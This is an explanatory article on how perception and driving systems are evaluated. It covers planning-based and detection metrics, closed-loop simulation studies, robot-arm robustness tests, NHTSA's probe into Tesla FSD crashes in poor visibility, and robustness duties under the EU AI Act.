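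The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities over these time steps:

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}\sum_{x}P_\Delta(x)\,\ln\frac{P_\Delta(x)}{Q_\Delta(x)}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the car is in cell *x* after a time Δ, given the true objects, and *Q* is the same probability given the detected objects. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of *P* to *Q* for each cell. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by *P*, so the cells that are likely in the plan based on the true objects count most. Identical plans score 0, and there is no upper limit.

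The calculation is easier to follow with one time step and two outcomes:

| Objects given to the planner | Brake | Drive on | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true objects | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Parked car behind missing | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Pedestrian ahead missing | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.146 |

For the missing pedestrian, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146. This is several hundred times the penalty for the missing parked car.

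PKL worked much as intended on nuScenes. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if those vehicles were close or fast. Judged by PKL, the worst mistake of MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, was a false box directly in front of the car that made a truck appear to be reversing. In the scene where MEGVII had its best PKL, the car was waiting at a traffic light, and several falsely detected pedestrians did not change its plan.

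They also asked paid online workers to choose the more dangerous of two sets of errors in the same scene. In all 75 scenes, PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score, the standard measure for that collection, ranked the two sets in opposite order. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Because the study left out scenes where the two measures agreed, this figure doesn't show how often people would agree with PKL in general. Some workers seem to have misunderstood the task, since they commented on collisions when the pictures showed only detection errors. The most important limitation is that workers judged how dangerous the errors looked, so the comparison didn't test how a car would drive with them.

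### Large changes of plan and real danger

PKL measures how much a plan changes but not how much harm the change would do. Suppose the planner would brake with a probability of 0.1 on a clear road, but a falsely detected pedestrian raises this to 0.8. The divergence is 1.146, the same as when the detector missed a real pedestrian, although an unnecessary stop is usually less harmful than hitting someone.

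Later metrics are meant to separate these cases without running a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts a detection as unsafe if it places the object's nearest surface too far beyond its true position, which makes the car seem to have more room than it does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates the effort needed to avoid a collision after each error.

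PKL is also hard to compare between conditions. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated it for all entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. These are the median PKL, where lower is better, and the mAP of two of them:

| Detector | mAP, all scenes | mAP, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah (laser scanner) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
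| MonoDIS (camera) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.22 |

MonoDIS lost almost three quarters of its mAP at night, but its PKL improved. In rain, both measures got worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning may be easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. The better night-time PKL is not evidence that MonoDIS is robust to darkness. A fairer test would compare its PKL with that of a detector that reports nothing in the same scenes, to show how much the detections help.

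Across all entries, the ranking by PKL was close to the ranking by mAP, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so the choice of measure matters most for the detectors a buyer would consider.

PKL also requires a confidence cut-off, because the planner treats every box as either present or absent. Raising Noah's cut-off for cars from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its PKL from 0.64 to 3.60, a much larger difference than the one between Noah and MonoDIS at their usual settings.

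### The nuScenes Detection Score

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) takes a simpler approach. It adds measures of how accurate each detection is, without asking what the car would do. Its formula is

$$\text{NDS}=\frac12\left[\text{mAP}+\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\right]$$

The five errors *e* measure position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.50 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 1.30 and 0.20. The speed error exceeds 1 and scores 0, so the accuracy part is (0.70 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0 + 0.80)/5 = 0.57. The NDS is (0.50 + 0.57)/2 = 0.535.

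NDS counts a predicted box as a hit if its centre is close enough to the true box's centre, regardless of the boxes' IoU. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the score, explains that a small error in position can leave no overlap for a pedestrian or bicycle.

Because NDS limits how much each error can count, a speed error of 1.3 metres per second lowers the score as much as one of 10. The five errors also cover only the objects the detector found, so a detector that misses all the difficult ones may look more accurate. Like mAP, NDS treats a distant object the same as a near one.

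### Sixteen detectors in simulated traffic

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested which of these measures best predicts how well a car drives in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They installed 16 detectors in turn in the same simulated car and drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic in CARLA. The detectors used a laser scanner and came from eight designs, each saved once after 36 hours of training and again after 72. The planner, PlanT, stayed the same.

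One outcome was the number of collisions. The other was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle, for which the usual penalty is a factor of 0.60, scores 48%. These are the sizes of the correlations, without their signs:

| Offline measure | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
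| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Distance between the ends of the two plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The measures based on plans did worse than NDS and ordinary average precision on both outcomes. Schreier and colleagues therefore advise against relying on planner-based measures alone. However, they tested the distance in metres between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detections, not PKL itself. This distance treats a metre towards oncoming traffic the same as a metre short of a parking space. They also averaged over all frames, which hides brief errors. A plan that is 10 metres off for one second of a 100-second drive adds as much to the average as one that is 10 centimetres off throughout.

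Sixteen detectors are also too few to rank the measures with confidence. If the detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with driving score would be 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and 0.47 to 0.92 for the average distance between plans. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the sixteen include two versions of each design.

The best measure depends on which outcome it is meant to predict. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They note that such weighting favours defensive driving, which completes less of the route.

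Their first caveat is that every result depends on PlanT. Another planner might rely more on an object's heading, for instance, and errors in heading would then do more harm. PlanT also received the true lane and traffic-light information from the simulator, so errors in detecting lanes or traffic lights could not affect the results.

The correlations may also be higher than a developer would see in practice, because Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from recordings of the same drives that produced the collisions. A developer normally scores a detector on a fixed set of images from someone else's driving, which may not contain the situations that the detector's own errors lead to. Developers still have a strong incentive to use offline scores, because in this study they took about four minutes per detector to calculate, compared with three days for the simulated drives.

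### When there are no boxes to score

In many newer systems, a driving policy turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and throttle commands, without a separate detector. The usual offline test compares these outputs with what a human or expert program did in the same recorded situation.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of one policy in CARLA on the same set of routes. Two offline measures that had done well in an earlier, simpler study correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The best existing measure reached about 0.61.

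This is consistent with the higher figures for detectors. A detector's boxes can be compared with the actual objects, but there is often more than one safe way to drive. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left and the policy passes it on the right, the offline error is large, although both may be safe. Schreier and colleagues also kept the planner fixed, so only perception could cause differences in driving. A driving policy, however, can detect a pedestrian correctly and still brake too late.

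Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to situations where the policy is uncertain. They run the policy several times on each image with some of its internal connections randomly switched off. If the outputs vary widely, the image is probably difficult. The uncertainty-weighted error is the ordinary error multiplied by this variance raised to an adjustable power.

Suppose the variance is 0.01 on an empty road and 0.09 at a crossing, and the power is 1. One policy has errors of 0.2 on the road and 0.1 at the crossing, and another has errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Both have an average error of 0.15, but their weighted errors are 0.0055 and 0.0095, so the policy with the larger error at the crossing scores worse.

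The new measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, an increase of 0.08, which was reported as a relative improvement of over 13%. In terms of squared correlation, the measure explains about 48% of the variation in driving score, up from about 37%. It combines several errors using optimised weights, and fitting those weights to the same 82 policies would exaggerate the gain.

A more serious problem is that a policy can be confident and wrong. If its outputs hardly vary, its errors get almost no weight, however large they are. Using another policy's variances may avoid this. When Aich and colleagues applied the variances from a single well-trained policy to all the others, the correlation was 0.73, slightly higher than with each policy's own variances. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from finding the difficult images, which a tester could do without trusting the policy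 under test.

When the comparison was repeated with small remote-controlled vehicles, the weighted error did best in short, staged scenarios, but the plain error had a higher correlation with the driving score on longer outdoor routes.

### Offline scores that include collisions

An offline test can also check whether the planned path would hit anything. The PDM score does this for a four-second path among recorded traffic. It multiplies the scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of the scores for progress, comfort and time to collision.

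*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published offline scores with closed-loop results in CARLA. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between plain path error and driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between PDM score and driving score was 0.90. SafeDrive had the best results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it ranked third by PDM score and fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower CARLA rank to penalties for driving too slowly, which the PDM score lacks.

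Aich and colleagues found in their tests that the PDM score predicted driving less well than the uncertainty-weighted error did. Their 82 policies were variants of one design, many deliberately degraded, while Wang's group compared eight separately developed systems of very different quality. Neither result establishes how well the PDM score would distinguish between two good systems.

Even a score that predicts driving well across existing systems may stop doing so once developers train for it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted a published planner to recordings from a new vehicle and tested it on 90 four-second events with computer-generated camera images:

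| Training | Offline score | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then rewarding the offline score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Instead rewarding repeated execution | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version that scored highest offline, on an extended form of the PDM score, had the most collisions. Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of each path. The car makes a new plan about every half second, and this version began each plan 0.70 metres per second faster than the car was moving. Such an error barely changes the offline score, but the car repeats it with every new plan. If nothing counteracted it, seven plans would add almost 5 metres per second in under four seconds.

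The last version in the table learned from rewards that accounted for this repetition. It scored almost the same offline as the version that only imitated drivers, but its success rate was 11 points higher. There are few events, and Zhu and colleagues chose half of them because the published planner had failed on them offline. When they repeated the training on a public data set, rewarding the offline score raised the success rate slightly, so the conflict does not always arise.

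### Robot arms under 22 disturbances

Robots that handle objects have a similar gap between clean scores and behaviour. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, written instructions and usually readings from the robot's joints into movements. The models controlled a simulated robot on 40 tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Each model made 200 attempts under normal conditions and 13,200 that each had one of 22 disturbances at one of three severities.

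| Model | Success, clean | Success, disturbed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

The last column is the same kind of ratio as rPC for detectors. Every model lost at least a third of its successes, but only the middle of the ranking changed. CogACT rose from fifth to third, and AVA-VLA fell from joint third to fifth. The clean test barely separated these two models, which were two successes apart in 200 attempts, but under disturbance they were almost nine points apart.

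The average hides failures that would rule out a model for some uses. With one irrelevant clause added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every time, while the other five models kept about 60% to 73% of their success rate on unaltered inputs. TBD-VLA ranked second overall but kept only 0.5% of its success rate when it lost all readings of the robot's own position. CogACT did only slightly worse with all of these readings missing than with some of them missing. For a robot with unreliable joint sensors, CogACT would be the better choice despite its lower average.

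The average also depends on the mix of disturbances. Ten of the 22 affect the camera image, and only two affect the objects in the scene, the kind that every model found easiest to handle. Chen and colleagues weight all 22 equally and point out that a particular workplace may need different weights. They tested disturbances one at a time and only in simulation.

Some of the worst failures were unrelated to recognising objects. When the robot carried out each command five steps late, every model kept less than half of its success rate under normal conditions, and the worst kept 16%. This test left the camera images unaltered, so an image-corruption score would not have measured this weakness.

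## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads can reveal weaknesses that recorded images and simulators miss. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes but requires driver supervision. It perceives the road only through cameras.

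### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, lists four crashes. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA found all four through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving functions.

In March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation and began an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes. NHTSA opened the engineering analysis the same day with a document of the same title (NHTSA, 2026).

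| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

The safest reading of the crash figures is one death and at least one injury. Reuters reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes, which matches NHTSA's count of incidents. But two injury crashes should have injured at least two people, and NHTSA lists only one injury. NHTSA does not explain the difference. It may have counted the fatal crash as an injury incident in 2026, which it apparently did not do in 2024, or one of the figures may be wrong.

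The engineering analysis also includes six more recent incidents that NHTSA calls potentially related. They are not among the nine.

### What NHTSA has found and what it suspects

In the 2024 stage, the alleged problem was that FSD failed to react properly to poor visibility. In the 2026 stage, it was that FSD failed to detect that its view was impaired and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, calls this an "alleged defect". The agency had not concluded that a defect exists.

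In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Based on these cases, NHTSA is concerned more broadly that FSD does not adequately warn drivers when glare or airborne material such as dust reduces visibility. NHTSA has the same concern about an updated version of the warning function, but says it does not know when Tesla released the update or which cars have it. The public evidence against the updated version is therefore weaker than the evidence against the original.

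The investigation does not cover all bad weather, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can compensate for, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on.

### Tesla's position

Tesla says that FSD handles the most stressful parts of driving but that drivers must pay attention and intervene if necessary. Tesla also tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel, as Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, pointed out in an email to the company.

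Little is publicly known about Tesla's answers to the technical questions. NHTSA first sent questions in November 2024. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), submitted with its reply, asks NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently because competitors could use it to improve their own vehicles. Tesla may therefore have a technical defence that outsiders cannot assess.

Some of Tesla's publicity is hard to reconcile with its manuals. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

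One of the 24 requests in the July letter concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) treats the request as aimed at that decision. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does. NHTSA considers the document relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title is not enough to establish what Tesla knew.

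Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and Tesla's own tests. This extension, granted on 6 August, is the latest confirmed step. Whether the engineering analysis was still open in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

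### How a car can tell that it sees too little

A detector that finds no car in thick fog returns the same empty list as it would on an empty road, so the software that plans the car's path cannot use the list to distinguish a clear road from a hidden one. A separate function, degradation detection, assesses the quality of the view. It might check for low contrast, a washed-out area around the sun or unusually low confidence scores from the detector.

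Tesla added such a function when it switched to using only cameras, but has not published how it works. NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it asks how many training examples show fog, glare or dust and where Tesla set the threshold for a warning, so both are probably trained classifiers.

NHTSA also requests four counts for each version: correct warnings, false warnings, missed degradations and correct silences. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes and has a degraded view for 100 of them:

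| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded view | 90 | 10 |
| Good view | 198 | 9,702 |

The monitor misses 10% of the degraded minutes and gives a false alarm in only 2% of the good ones, yet 198 of its 288 warnings (69%) are false. A driver who gets about two false warnings for every real one may learn to ignore them all. Overall accuracy would be a useless indicator here, because a monitor that never gave a warning would be right in 99% of the minutes, compared with 97.9% for this one.

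A developer can reduce a monitor's false alarms by raising its cut-off, but the monitor will then usually miss more degradations. NHTSA has asked Tesla what trade-offs it observed when it reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

### Warning time

These counts don't show whether a warning comes early enough. If a driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a car travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) on dry asphalt covers 73 metres before braking starts and another 58 metres before it stops, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. At 65 mph, the car would cover those 131 metres in 4.5 seconds, so the driver needs the warning at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

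If fog hides the obstacle until it is 80 metres away, a warning that depends on seeing the obstacle comes 51 metres too late, so the monitor has to react to the fog itself. A warning one second before impact might count as correct in the table above, although it would be almost useless.

A suitable indicator is the share of episodes of degraded visibility in which the driver gets enough time to respond. An average warning time can hide failures, since four warnings 10 seconds ahead and one at the moment of impact average 8 seconds. NHTSA asks for several intervals, including the time from when an obscurity comes into view until FSD recognises it, from first detection to the alert, and from the alert until FSD switches off.

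The driver must also notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. Someone looking out of the side window is more likely to miss an alert without a chime, though the change may be a sensible response to frequent false alarms. It would not affect the monitor's detection counts. NHTSA has not publicly attributed any particular crash to the change.

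### Errors that remain without a warning

A degraded view is dangerous mainly because it leads to errors, but perception can also fail in perfect light. The remaining error rate covers both cases. It is the share of all situations in which perception is wrong and the monitor gives no warning, so that the system continues as if it were right. It belongs with a second figure, the remaining accuracy rate:

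$$\text{RER}=\frac{N_{\text{wrong, no warning}}}{N_{\text{all}}}\qquad\qquad \text{RAR}=\frac{N_{\text{right, no warning}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Suppose perception is wrong in 50 of 1,000 situations. The monitor gives a warning in 40 of these and also in 100 of the 950 situations where perception is right. That leaves 10 situations where perception is wrong and there is no warning, so the remaining error rate is 10/1,000 = 1%. It also leaves 850 where perception is right and there is no warning, so the remaining accuracy rate is 850/1,000 = 85%. A monitor that always gave a warning would have a remaining error rate of 0, but the car would be unusable because the remaining accuracy rate would also be 0.

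If six of the ten remaining errors happened in clear weather, even perfect detection of fog and glare would lower the remaining error rate only from 1% to 0.6%. A developer who reports only how well the monitor detects fog would leave those six errors out.

### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

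The update could have affected a crash without preventing it, because an earlier warning prevents a crash only if the driver has time to react and does so. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six crashes.

Still, three out of nine is not an estimate of how often the update works. NHTSA selected these cases because they ended in a crash, so they exclude drives on which the original monitor gave a timely warning. They also do not show how many false alarms the update would add. Even if the nine were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share would run from 12% to 65%.

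The figure could also be too favourable if Tesla's engineers used some of the nine crashes to design the update, because they would then find that it helps in those cases. A better test would run both versions on new recordings of fog, glare and dust, including many uneventful drives, and compare missed degradations, false alarms and warning times.

In April 2025, Tesla told investors that it had developed "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Better processing of the camera's readings may well help against glare, but it cannot recover light that dense fog scatters before the light reaches the lens.

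### A 25-fold improvement in what?

Manufacturers with large fleets can also measure reliability from everyday driving. On 21 November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of customers. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases". The release notes attribute a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" to the new version's image-processing network. These quantities differ because a car might handle a case badly without the driver intervening, or the driver might intervene when the car was about to handle it well.

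Tesla did not give a baseline, as Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, noted. To interpret the claim, a reader would need to know:

- what makes an intervention critical, and whether a person or a program decides
- whether the rate is per mile, per hour or per trip
- which earlier version and which cars Tesla used for comparison
- whether roads, weather and drivers were the same for both versions
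- how many interventions there were.

The first customers received version 15 on the day of the announcement, so the figure presumably comes from Tesla's internal testing.

The mix of conditions matters because a large overall gain can leave a dangerous condition unchanged. Suppose each version drives a million miles, 10,000 of them in fog:

| Critical interventions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
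| Clear weather | 980 | 20 |
| Fog | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 |

The total for critical interventions falls by a factor of 25, but the new version is no better in fog. Half of its critical interventions now happen in fog, which accounts for 1% of the miles. In its release notes, Tesla mentions better speed control in bad weather but gives no separate figure for it.

The ratio is also imprecise when there are few interventions. If testers counted 50 with the old version and 2 with the new one over the same distance, the ratio would be 25, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to more than 200.

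A more basic weakness is that interventions depend on the driver. Someone who trusts the car, or is looking at a phone, intervenes less. Version 15 also makes driver monitoring less strict in its faster driving modes, which could lower the intervention rate even if perception does not improve. In fog, a monitor that fails to warn the driver, which is the failure NHTSA is investigating, may also lower the rate.

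### Which crashes enter the count

Crash statistics do not depend on a driver's decision to intervene, but someone still has to identify the relevant crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. A search for fog crashes will miss any that were not labelled as happening in fog. The nine crashes are therefore better treated as a minimum. If labelling improved over time, the number of known crashes could also rise while the true number fell.

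The crash count also depends on the time window used. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) covers crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact. The July 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds. A crash in which the driver took over from FSD 20 seconds before impact therefore counts under the first rule but not the second.

US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal allege that Tesla's public safety statistics use a window of only five seconds. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) relies largely on a Reuters investigation. They also allege that Tesla compared its own crashes involving airbag deployment with a broader federal category, crashes after which a vehicle was towed. That category includes many milder crashes, so the comparison would make FSD look safer. They further allege that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with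 the much older average car on US roads. These are the senators' claims, not findings by NHTSA.

Tesla's documents often use "regressions" to measure performance, and NHTSA has asked what the term means and whether the formula has changed over time. Without that information, it is unclear whether a fall in regressions reflects a better system or a narrower definition.

### How many miles without a death?

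Estimating risk from the nine crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove in comparable conditions. Crash reports under the Standing General Order do not include mileage. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which would be enough to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD. It did not ask for mileage by weather, which a crash rate for fog would require.

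For very rare events, even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the risk is a constant *λ* per mile, the probability of no events in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). The highest risk that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose the benchmark is one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the average on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse, its developer needs 300 million miles without a death. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. A system exactly as safe as the benchmark would have three deaths on average over that distance, so it would pass this test only 5% of the time. A system ten times safer would pass 74% of the time.

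After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs 474 million miles. FSD has had at least one death in poor visibility, so the 3/*n* bound, which assumes no deaths, no longer applies to its whole history. A developer might restart the count of deaths for each software version, but only if it also resets the mileage to zero.

Suppose that 1% of all miles are in fog. A record of 300 million miles without a death then contains only 3 million foggy miles, so the upper bound for fog is one death per million miles, a hundred times the benchmark. To show that the system meets the benchmark in fog, the developer would need 300 million foggy miles without a death, which would take 30 billion miles of driving in total.

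Such mileages are less impractical for a fleet as large as Tesla's. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla claimed that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, they cover 300 million miles in 35 hours and 30 billion in about 146 days. But that total seems to include driving without FSD, which is no evidence about FSD. The relevant miles are those that a single version of FSD drove in fog, and Tesla would have to record the weather and find every death that occurred during them.

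The monitor is much easier to test, because fog is far more common than fatal crashes. If it detects the degradation in time in all 300 of 300 encounters with fog, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The encounters must be independent, so 300 video frames from the same bank of fog would not be enough. They should also resemble the fog that drivers meet, or the bound will apply only to the test conditions. Developers can collect such encounters from recorded drives or stage them in controlled tests in bad weather.

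## Robustness in the EU AI Act and technical standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make those systems robust, but it sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness. A provider is a company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that identifies people remotely by their faces, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

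### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. A good score at release is therefore not enough if a new camera or site later lowers it.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. It does not require anyone to use these benchmarks.

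Article 15(3) requires providers to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested. Neither article prescribes a metric, so one provider could declare recall at an IoU of 0.5 and another mAP averaged over stricter thresholds, and a buyer could not compare the two figures.

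Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans, such as stopping a machine when its camera is dirty. Systems that keep learning during use need protection against feedback loops. For example, if a crowd counter misses people in shadow and then retrains on its own counts, it becomes more likely to miss them.

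The Act treats resistance to attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data, as cybersecurity under paragraph 5. Corruptions and distribution shift fall under the general wording of paragraphs 1 and 4.

"As resilient as possible" is also hard to reconcile with "appropriate", because a provider can nearly always add another sensor or backup. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

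### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

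Many systems will be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one scanner of a given model before the August 2028 date may keep selling that model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment leaves open whether retraining the network on new images is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

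The amendment did not reword Article 15, but it may narrow its effect. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection and parts of Articles 9 to 15 therefore need not apply. A system can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its accuracy or robustness requirements, by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

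### Cars fall under type approval

Article 15 does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act relies on sectoral legislation instead for motor vehicles and some other products. For cars, that means type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it.

A single clause links the AI Act to EU vehicle law. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in new implementing rules on AI safety components under the vehicle safety regulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the clause for the general type-approval regulation. The clause binds the Commission when it writes vehicle rules, so it gives carmakers nothing to comply with until those rules exist. According to the 2026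 amendment, sectoral laws will adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", but it gives no date for cars.

The amendment moved machinery into the same group as cars, but machinery has a deadline. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The European standard is still unwritten

A harmonised standard could make "appropriate" more concrete. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a finished standard reflects the Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, if a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

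CEN and CENELEC at first planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows that the draft completed the committee stage on 5 May 2026. By July, the same number was being used for a standard on transparency, according to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now shows accuracy and robustness as separate projects, Parts 4 and 5, which both began on 4 August 2026.

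Anyone looking for the current draft can easily find the wrong one. DIN also lists a draft dated January 2027 that is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but has an abstract about transparency. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers to the old joint draft as well.

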